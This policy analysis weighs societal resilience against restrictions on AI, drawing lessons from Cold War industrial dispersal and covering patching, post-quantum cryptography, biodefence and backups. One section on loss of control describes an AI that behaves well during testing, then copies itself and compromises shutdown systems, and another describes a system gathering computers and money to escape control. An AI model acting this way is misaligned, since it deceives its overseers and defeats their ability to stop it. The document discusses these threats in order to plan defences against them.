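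In *d/acc*, a follow-up a year later, Buterin (2025) explained the political reasoning. Where attack is easier than defence, he argued, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or submit to whoever can protect them. Cleaner indoor air and more secure software protect people without giving anyone that power. Buterin distrusted central authority partly because it can make a danger worse, and cited the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that COVID-19 spread through the air. He also doubted that governments could slow technology indefinitely, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He counted nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far, but did not expect such strategies to work forever.

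Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, gave policymakers a more systematic way to look for defences. They divided the path from a new AI capability to large-scale damage into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Most policies for advanced AI, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues called measures that act on the later steps "adaptation".

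Bernardi and colleagues divided measures against AI-enabled harm into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal its designs and sell them to a foreign government. As avoidance, the company can make staff contact details harder to find. As defence, it can train staff to spot such emails and let very few employees open sensitive files. As remedy, it can store false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files mislead the buyer.

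A simple formula shows why they wanted all three. The expected damage, E, is

E = N × p × L

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each succeeds, and L is the average loss from a success. Avoidance reduces N, defence reduces p and remedy reduces L. Three modest measures that each halve one term would together cut the damage to an eighth. That calculation assumes that the measures do not fail together, as they might if the email filter and the backup system ran on the same faulty software.

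Bernardi and colleagues expected controls on AI itself to weaken as training became cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator controlling every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to monitor very small firms and perhaps individuals. Safeguards on released models are also fairly easy to remove, and thieves can steal unreleased models. Even effective safeguards hinder some legitimate users, since a model that will not discuss virology is less useful to medical students.

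Bernardi and colleagues compared the choice to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent. About 27 percent of climate finance goes to such preparation. The comparison supports having both kinds of policy, but does not show how to split an AI budget. They offered their measures as illustrations and made no claim about how well any would work.

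### Why some preparations cannot wait

If AI will soon be able to design better vaccines and write safer software, a government might reasonably wait for it to do so. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accepted this argument for some tasks, such as drug discovery, where searching by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster. They rejected waiting where a danger will arrive before AI can help with it, an opportunity will close early, or the work takes years.

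Their larger argument was that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimated that AI's total cognitive work was growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI's total roughly matched the human one, research would speed up enormously, but human decision-making and political institutions would not keep pace. In their thought experiment, a Cuban missile crisis that unfolded ten times as fast would have lasted 31 hours.

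The argument about lead times does not depend on all of that forecast, which may be wrong. A government that stockpiles protective equipment too early pays for storage and loses some interest on the money. One that starts too late may have no equipment when an engineered disease appears, and MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that without very substantial preparation, a single release of such a disease could kill most people on Earth. The case for starting early is weaker for equipment that quickly becomes obsolete or protects against only one of many possible threats.

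The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays from 2025, gives a political reason for hardening society before a disaster. Its title refers to the danger that states and companies will stop investing in people once AI can do their work. After an AI-caused disaster, frightened voters might let a government put all advanced AI under one authority, which could make this danger worse. Hardening society beforehand would make such a disaster less likely and remove the excuse for centralising control. The essays call for government projects modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development and production of COVID-19 vaccines. They would also require firms that make DNA to check their customers, so even this decentralised approach needs some compulsion.

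### The case for restriction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put much more weight on keeping dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They reasoned that threats of retaliation can often deter a government with cities and industries to lose, but may not deter a terrorist group, so governments have to limit what such a group can do.

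Their main proposal was to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and the buyer would report any resale. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could also estimate its position from the time signals took to reach it, and switch itself off if it was in the wrong country. Companies would guard the parameters of their best models, since a thief could use them to run a copy, and would block dangerous requests from customers.

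Restricting chips has a practical advantage over hardening because only a few companies can make the best chips, and chips are physical objects that officials can count. Hospitals, water companies and power stations number in the tens of thousands, and an attacker can pick the least prepared. Chip restrictions also limit how many copies of a model a group can run, even if it steals the model. Hendrycks and colleagues thought several imperfect barriers would greatly reduce what terrorists could do, although they did not expect to stop all smuggling.

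Derek Thompson, an American journalist, called for strong controls on AI because it is hard to predict. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential 2025 essay that compared AI to electricity and the car. He agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal, but argued that cars did not improve themselves and that AI models develop abilities their makers did not foresee. In his view, this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

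The strength of this argument is that society cannot harden itself against an ability nobody knows about. If a company discovers only after release that its model can find serious flaws in banking software, banks and criminals learn of it at the same time. A government that can delay the release until testers have examined the model gives the banks a head start on fixing those flaws.

Thompson's essay appeared in May 2026, while Washington was reacting to Anthropic's AI model Mythos, which had strong hacking abilities. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, Pethokoukis (2026) opposed giving the government a veto over models but conceded that Mythos had already changed the political debate.

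A forecast of faster AI progress strengthens the case for controls. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. The resulting systems would overturn any estimate of what AI cannot do, including those defenders use to decide what needs protecting.

### How long a restriction lasts

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, replied to Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They called nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Enriched uranium is extremely difficult to make, so controlling it has worked fairly well, though this has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and occasional military force. The main techniques for building AI, by contrast, are public,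 and rivals can match the leading models within months. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are also only months behind.

A government that wanted to limit access to powerful AI for years would therefore have to go much further than controlling chips, by licensing new models, restricting open-weight releases and limiting paid online access. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that these rules would fall mainly on companies and users who had harmed nobody, and that an emergency order could bypass the normal checks on government power. They also expected the next powerful digital technology to bring demands for similar powers. If society had neglected its other defences, a single breakthrough that made training cheap could leave all of it exposed at once.

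A limit on computing power could quickly lose its effect as training methods improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a group with one percent of a leading company's computing power could match the company's current model in a little over four years, or sooner with better chips or faster progress.

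Kapoor and Narayanan cited software testing as evidence for resilience. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that earlier transitions were rough and that teenagers once brought down major websites. Their example suits software better than other systems because a company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day.

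The time that a restriction buys matters only in relation to the time that defenders need. If hardening a system takes h months and a restriction delays attackers by r months, the system is exposed for

max(0, h − r)

months. A six-month delay fully protects software that its makers can repair in three. It helps much less if a hospital needs three years to replace its equipment, because 30 months of exposure remain. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. For slow systems, their answer was to start hardening now, while supporters of nonproliferation would try to make the delay longer.

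### Civil defence as a model

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026), Brian Jackson presented resilience as a way for countries to compete. He borrowed the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost about $13 billion. Jackson expected AI agents, which act without waiting for a person, to cause more accidents of this kind.

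A country that gets advanced AI first could therefore lose its lead to one that handles accidents better. Jackson illustrated this with a runner-up whose accident costs are 5 percent lower. If AI brings each country benefits of B a year, accidents cost the leader C a year, and the runner-up starts d years later, the runner-up's total gain catches up after

t = d × (B − 0.95C) / (0.05C)

years. If accidents consume 90 percent of the benefits, a runner-up two years behind catches up in about six and a half years. If they consume half, it needs 42 years. The argument is therefore strong only where accidents cost nearly as much as AI brings in, and the illustration leaves out what the runner-up spends on resilience.

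Jackson modelled his proposals on Cold War civil defence and American preparations for terrorism after 2001, in which national resilience was supposed to come from actions at every level. Under his proposals, a household would keep some money where its AI agent could not reach it. Firms would limit what their agents could do, and power companies would keep a way to operate without AI. Local emergency managers would find out in advance whether they had the authority to disconnect a data centre. The national government would educate the public and use insurance and liability rules to encourage these measures.

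He acknowledged that civil defence was only a narrow slice of Cold War strategy. Civil defence is also a discouraging precedent for relying on local action, because Washington's 1958 shelter policy left most shelter construction to householders and local governments. Jackson saw a related problem among firms. A company may not pay for protection if a careless supplier could still expose it to harm. He suggested that firms form coalitions or that governments take the lead.

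### When nobody can carry out the recovery

Jackson set aside the most extreme scenarios, and Kapoor and Narayanan's reply dealt with people misusing AI. Neither answers the most serious objection to relying on resilience, which is that an AI much more capable than people might leave nobody able to recover.

MacAskill and Moorhouse described how an AI with goals of its own might behave well during testing. By the time its developers discovered the deception, it could have copied itself widely and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. Societies usually improve their defences after an accident, but they would have no second chance after this one. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of loss of control causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. These estimates are personal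 judgments about something that has never happened, but they are too high to ignore.

Such an event fixes L in the formula for expected damage at nearly everything people have, so remedies contribute nothing and only avoidance and defence are left. Bernardi and colleagues considered a slower version, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions because AI seems cheaper or better. As a remedy, they proposed that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. That would work only if the agencies still had the power to remove them. They also listed research to make AI act as people wish, which goes beyond adapting society to AI because it changes the AI.

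Hardening could still help against a moderately capable AI. A system trying to escape control would need computers, money and perhaps laboratories. Good security would make each harder to get and give people more time to notice the attempt. This protection becomes less reliable as AI becomes more capable, because a more capable system might find weaknesses that no defender had thought of.

Buterin took the objection more seriously than most advocates of resilience. He said the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to build all the defences he wanted. He first proposed making people who use, supply or develop AI legally liable for the damage it causes. If that was not enough, he favoured a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips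 would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so no country could exempt its own.

Nonproliferation does not solve the problem either, because keeping chips from terrorists leaves the most capable systems with the largest developers, any of which might lose control. To address that danger, Hendrycks and colleagues relied mainly on deterrence between states, which would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed too dangerous. They advised against burying data centres, because this would be slow, would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and could upset the balance of threats. They preferred remote sites, a selective form of dispersal, so that an attack on a data centre would not hit a city. The loss-of-control objection is thus a better argument for slowing the most advanced projects than for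 limiting who may own chips.

### Who pays

Resilience appeals to AI companies because they can keep selling their products while others pay for much of the protection. Restrictions put the cost on the companies, although licensing could help the largest of them by removing competitors that charge nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan thought restrictions appealed to politicians because they burden the firms that create the risk, and because a president can impose some of them alone. Resilience needs new laws and money, cooperation between agencies, and action by thousands of local bodies. Kapoor and Narayanan thought decades of added procedures and veto points had left the American government bad at this kind of coordinated work.

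The people who pay for protection also receive only part of the benefit. Suppose better security costs a hospital $1 million a year, saves it $600,000 in expected losses and saves the organisations connected to it another $900,000. Society gains $500,000, but the hospital loses $400,000, so it needs a subsidy or a legal requirement. Buterin suggested holding owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe. That would give the hospital a reason to spend, but it would also make a victim of the takeover pay for part of the damage.

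Public spending on these defenses has been small compared with private investment in AI. In 2021 Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local governments' computer security. Jackson put American investment in advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, around a thousand times as much. Two federal research agencies ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, with prizes of about $30 million. The White House's 2025 AI plan called for better biosecurity and more capacity to respond to AI incidents, but did not itself fund them. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action even on widely supported measures such as independent audits.

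In September 2025, California enacted a law requiring the largest AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. These reports can help officials prepare, but the law gives hospitals and water companies no money to protect themselves.

Companies and their foundations have provided some of the money. OpenAI began a $1 million grant programme for cybersecurity in 2023. In October 2025 it announced that its foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", without saying how much each would get. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could find flaws in important software. Kapoor and Narayanan called these programmes important but insufficient. The programmes also leave the choice of what to protect largely to firms whose products add to the danger.

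Resilience spending faces less opposition than dispersal did in 1951, when northern members of Congress united against a rule that would have sent new defence plants elsewhere. Protecting a hospital in Alabama takes nothing from one in Massachusetts. But resilience spending also has fewer eager supporters, because preventing a disaster brings a district no visible jobs. Giving every state a share of the money could win votes in Congress, much as Truman won over the regions by promising that each could keep its industry. The money would then be divided according to political support, and the least protected hospitals and power stations might not get enough of it.

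## How today's hardening measures fare against the reasons dispersal failed

American industry stayed concentrated partly because of regional politics and partly for reasons to do with weapons, money and time. Together, these reasons suggest five tests for measures that would harden society against AI-enabled harm.

A measure should stay useful when the attacker changes method. The ten-mile line of 1951 lost much of its value once hydrogen bombs could cause damage beyond it, whereas stored fuel and ammunition would have been useful whichever industries the Soviet Union bombed. A measure should also cost the defender less than the attacker must spend to overcome it. Scattering steelworks and towns would have cost several times as much as the extra bombs needed to destroy them, while Paul Baran's communications network would have cost less than the bombers needed to defeat it.

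A measure also has to be ready before the danger arrives. Truman's dispersal policy needed decades to move much industry, but the first hydrogen bomb test came fifteen months after the policy began. The fourth criterion is whether a measure's benefits justify its cost even if no catastrophe occurs. Dispersal did not meet it, but the interstate highways did because they were useful for ordinary driving.

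Finally, a measure needs someone with both the power and the motive to carry it out. The US government wanted industry to disperse but would not force firms to move. Soviet ministries preferred to keep their factories together, though they could have scattered them. Meeting this condition does not make a measure wise, since Mao's government had both the power and the motive and moved industry at enormous cost.

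These tests come from a few cases judged in hindsight, and a measure that fails one of them can still be worthwhile. A fallout shelter has no benefit in peacetime but could save a family in a war. The first two tests also assume an opponent who watches and adapts. A faulty AI agent that deletes a company's files does not look for the next weak point, so protection against accidents can be simpler than protection against enemies.

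### Cheaper AI for both sides

In the 1950s bombs became cheap compared with what they could destroy, and the nearest equivalent today is the falling price of AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 in computing now would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. By the cube-root rule, the area one bomb could destroy grew about 63-fold in the seven years between Nagasaki and the first hydrogen bomb test. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score would fall by the same factor in about 19 months.

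The rate varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and threefold on another. Benchmark scores are also only a rough guide to what an attacker can do. But access is spreading as well as getting cheaper. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less.

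Cheaper bombs did nothing to make factories cheaper to move, whereas defenders get the same fall in AI prices as attackers. Whether this helps them depends on their other costs. Suppose that finding a flaw costs both sides c in computing today, that the defender then spends h_D on people and equipment, and that the attacker spends h_A. After t years, the defender's spending for each dollar the attacker spends, X, is

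X = (c / 13ᵗ + h_D) / (c / 13ᵗ + h_A)

If c is $1,000, h_D is $500 and h_A is $100, the defender spends $1.36 for each dollar the attacker spends today, $3.26 after one year and $4.78 after two. The ratio approaches five as c falls, because human costs come to make up nearly all the spending on both sides. If the human costs were reversed, the same fall in prices would favour the defender just as strongly. Defenders therefore benefit most from reducing the work that AI has not yet made cheap.

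### Finding and repairing software flaws

Software defence shows this imbalance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations used the company's Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in one month, mostly in their own software. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

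Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May 2026 maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some asked the company to slow down. By November total findings had risen to 37,966, but Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 as fixed, or 0.6 percent, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the two months before that count, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 repairs.

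The ledger probably understates what the project achieved. It appears to cover only open-source code, and it lagged behind Anthropic's other records. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September the company's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, while the ledger listed 202. VulnCheck also sells information about software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic for customers' attention. But outsiders cannot determine how much the project achieved while Anthropic withholds the details of most findings, as the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*.

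Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, and that month it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results. Both practices move the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

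Most of the money went to finding flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that $2.5 million of the donations went to two security programmes connected with the foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The donations come to about $105 for each of the 37,966 findings, enough for an hour and a half of a programmer's time at $70 an hour. Maintainers can also use the credits to draft repairs, but someone still has to check that a repair does not break anything else.

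Many of these people are unpaid. In *Newsletter #017* (2026), Ulises Gascón writes that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October to give its volunteers a rest. No emergency occurred during the break. The foundation still published a record number of vulnerability notices in September, all before the pause.

Companies repair their own code faster because they control it, pay their programmers and lose customers after a breach. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers can make repairs but often lack the time, so paying them would probably improve the cost exchange more than buying another scan.

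A software patch protects a system only after someone installs it. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, according to figures from the credit-rating company Moody's (Poireault 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The security company Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Rapid7's data also show that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The samples differ, but if attackers began exploiting a flaw after three days and an organisation patched it after 87, the organisation would be exposed for about twelve weeks.

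Old flaws also pile up. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 firms, 86 to 97 percent of the serious flaws still open had been there for more than 90 days. These percentages overstate the usual delay, because flaws repaired quickly drop out of the count while neglected ones stay in it for years. They do show that a free repair can go unused for a long time.

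Defenders get a lot of protection for the money by installing the most urgent repairs first. Microsoft's researchers found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws (Tsarfaty and Begam, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, 2026). Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding, attackers are known to have used two.

That advice depends on attackers behaving as they have so far. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Human attackers have limited time and favour a few reliable methods, but cheap AI could make it worthwhile to try thousands of obscure flaws against small targets.

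Patching does only moderately well against a change of attack, because attackers can look for another flaw once one is closed. It still leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit if they and defenders tend to find the same ones. There is some evidence that they do, since maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws on Anthropic's September ledger before the company reported them. More robust measures, such as limiting what each program may do, work against flaws nobody has found yet.

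In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they gain from a sense of urgency. But if they are even roughly right, a hospital that takes three months to apply each patch cannot be ready in time, although a large software company can.

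### Replacing weakened cryptography

Nearly all secure connections start with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line and lets a user check who wrote a software update. The older systems, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics.

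AI has made the change more urgent. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have not published their methods or named the systems, so outsiders cannot judge how long an attacker would need. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a message from Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the discovery, advising people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

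Sound cryptography has the best cost exchange of any defence discussed here. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of trying every possible key but adds almost no work for the defender. Most of the expense is in finding and replacing old systems. The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimated that this would cost federal agencies $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or about $700 million a year. The estimate excludes national security systems, state governments and private firms.

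Whether the work can be finished in time depends on how long the data must stay secret. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this in a simple rule. An organisation is already too late if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to change systems, and z is the number of years until an attacker can break the old one. A clinic that must protect records for ten years and needs four to migrate is safe only if the old system holds for at least fourteen. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. New cryptography cannot protect what they have already copied.

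For sensitive data, official deadlines are later than this rule would suggest. A June 2026 order required agencies to convert their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). FedScoop reports that other federal systems have until 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years converting their own systems but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Most organisations will take longer because they have less money, older equipment and fewer engineers.

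The replacements may also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. In November, the company reported a new quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's two main standards. These findings are separate from the weaknesses in the December announcement.

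The lattice attack is impractical today, but it is a warning about the future. Experts had expected the work of a quantum attack to grow almost exponentially with n, the size of the mathematical building blocks. In Anthropic's attack, it grows much more slowly, roughly as n raised to the power of log n. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The group expects others to improve the attack soon.

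It recommended continuing the migration and combining two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. If each scheme had a 10 percent chance of failing within twenty years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. It also recommended making each scheme easy to replace. A well-designed program can switch to new cryptography with an update, whereas a firm that had built its factory just beyond the ten-mile line could not move it again when bombs became more powerful.

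Some equipment cannot be updated. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA told organisations to identify such machines and decide which to deal with first. An industrial controller with cryptography built into a chip, much like an old factory, has to be replaced entirely. Otto also quotes a security executive who expects critical infrastructure operators that lack money and staff to struggle most.

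The government has more leverage over cryptography than Truman had over factory sites. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and a supplier that refuses loses the sale. The budget director issued instructions for carrying out the June order two days after it was signed (Vought 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). A few large companies can also move much of the internet to these algorithms by updating their browsers, phones and cloud services. But customers will notice little benefit in an ordinary year, so a small firm with old equipment has less reason to hurry.

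### Protection against engineered disease

Biological defences consist largely of physical goods and services, so the Cold War record applies to them more directly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that information alone does not produce a biological attack, and that society can strengthen the checkpoints that come after an attacker has the information, whether or not AI is involved. One of these is DNA-synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

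Screening can adapt as methods change. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several partner organisations reported in Science that they had found a gap in existing screening software, and that its makers had distributed an improved version before publication. As with other software, one update can reach every firm that uses the program.

Gene-synthesis firms have more ability than incentive to screen orders. A firm that screens pays for the checks and turns away some customers, while everyone shares the benefit. Firms with about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity belong to a consortium that screens voluntarily, but only a legal requirement would remove the advantage of staying out. American policy has been unsteady. In 2024 the government told researchers with federal grants to buy only from firms that screen. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revised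 policy within 90 days, and the White House missed that deadline.

Respirators are less vulnerable to a change of attack because they filter the air a person breathes and so work against any airborne disease. But a government has to buy them before an outbreak. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a severe pandemic year. Factories could not make up the difference for months.

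Reusable respirators made of rubber or silicone cost about $30 each. Enough for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year if they lasted ten years, plus storage and fitting. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic costing $10 trillion has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. The respirators would recoup their purchase price by preventing 0.15 percent of that loss.

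Stockpiling respirators is a good bargain on average, but in most years it brings no visible return. A minister who cuts the stockpile will probably have left office before the next pandemic. The government can buy respirators, but it only occasionally has a motive to do so, usually just after a disaster.

Cleaner indoor air pays off sooner. Engineers often estimate the chance of infection in a shared room, P, with a formula that can be simplified to

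P = 1 − e^(−K/Q)

where Q is the flow of clean air and K stands for everything else, such as the number of infectious people and the time spent in the room. If P is 20 percent, doubling the clean air reduces it to about 11 percent, and doubling it again reduces it to about 5 percent. The formula assumes that air mixes evenly, so it overstates the protection for two people talking face to face.

Cleaner indoor air also reduces ordinary infections. The epidemiologist Donald Milton and colleagues studied 3,720 employees of the camera company Polaroid and linked about 35 percent of their short-term sick leave to lower ventilation. Workers in the better-ventilated buildings may have differed in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller. Portable filters can be installed within weeks for a few hundred dollars a room, while refitting large buildings takes years. Landlords or school boards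 often pay for these improvements, but most of the benefit goes to tenants, pupils and their families.

Early detection gives the other measures time to work. An American programme that tests arriving air travellers found two variants of the coronavirus 7 and 43 days before anyone else reported them in the country. If cases double every T days, acting d days earlier means facing fewer cases by a factor of

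2^(d/T)

If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier reduces the number of cases at detection by a factor of about eleven. The gain disappears if officials then wait two weeks to respond. Broad genetic sequencing can detect an unfamiliar disease that a test for one known virus would miss. These monitoring systems also track influenza and other common infections, which gives them some everyday value, but that has not secured their funding. The White House's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the national wastewater testing programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

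### Backups, manual work and second suppliers

When prevention fails, a backup may be the cheapest remedy. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, and the service that stored them had no copy elsewhere. At about $20 a terabyte, disks for a second copy would have cost roughly $17,000. Machines, staff and security would have added much more, but the total would still have been very small compared with the loss of years of work.

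A separate copy helps recovery from a fire, a criminal attack or an AI agent's mistake, so it is useful in ordinary years and remains so through many changes in attack methods. It cannot help with stolen secrets, and it can fail against slow corruption. If an intruder alters records for 60 days before anyone notices, and the organisation keeps copies for only 30, every copy contains the damage. Owners also need to practise restoring their systems. In a June 2026 statement, a body of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance told executives that "it is not enough to have controls" and that the controls must work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

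Manual fallbacks have worked. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the company still had people who knew how to use them.

AI could erode that ability. A firm that replaces its dispatchers with an AI agent saves their wages but loses their skills within a few years. Keeping some dispatchers in practice costs money, as spare factory capacity did in Germany. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by Jackson, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Many firms are thus delegating work before deciding who would take over if the agent failed.

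Using a second cloud or AI provider is the closest modern equivalent to dispersing factories. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply more than 60 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure, a form of agglomeration that occurs because very large data centres are cheap to run and customers want services that work together. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's automated systems in Virginia disrupted banks, airlines and messaging services for about 15 hours.

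If each of two providers works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, a customer able to use either would be without service for about 32 seconds a year instead of almost nine hours. The real gain is smaller because both may depend on the same software, network or login service. The customer also has to keep data and programs ready with both providers.

Suppose this adds $3 million a year to a company's costs and prevents a 15-hour failure every two years. A retailer that loses $100,000 an hour during a failure would save $750,000 a year on average, much less than it spends. A payment network that loses $2 million an hour would save $15 million a year. As with dispersal in the 1950s, the protection is worth buying selectively but usually not for everyone.

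Dependence on one AI provider may be easier to reduce. Many programs can send the same request to a different model, and an organisation can keep an open-weight model on its own hardware for routine work. Epoch AI found only a small lag between leading models and those that run on consumer hardware, which makes this more practical. The substitute needs testing beforehand, because a model that writes good letters may handle medical records badly.

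### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

A software patch can be copied to every system, while a dispersed factory had to be built again. If making a repair costs F, installing it costs i and n systems use it, the cost per system is

F / n + i

A software patch that costs $10,000 to write works out to one cent per system in writing costs when a million systems use it. Moving steelworks involved almost no cost that could be shared in this way, and each move was enormously expensive. A patch can also make an attacker's existing weapon useless, whereas dispersal did not disable bombs already in the Soviet stockpile.

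Copying helps attackers too. Unlike a bomb, which destroys one target, a method for exploiting a software flaw can be reused on every unpatched machine with almost no extra effort. A faulty update spreads just as easily, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Copying therefore favors whoever distributes a working exploit or fix first. It also helps only with measures that consist of information. Respirators, air filters and replacements for old industrial controllers still have to be bought and put in place one at a time.

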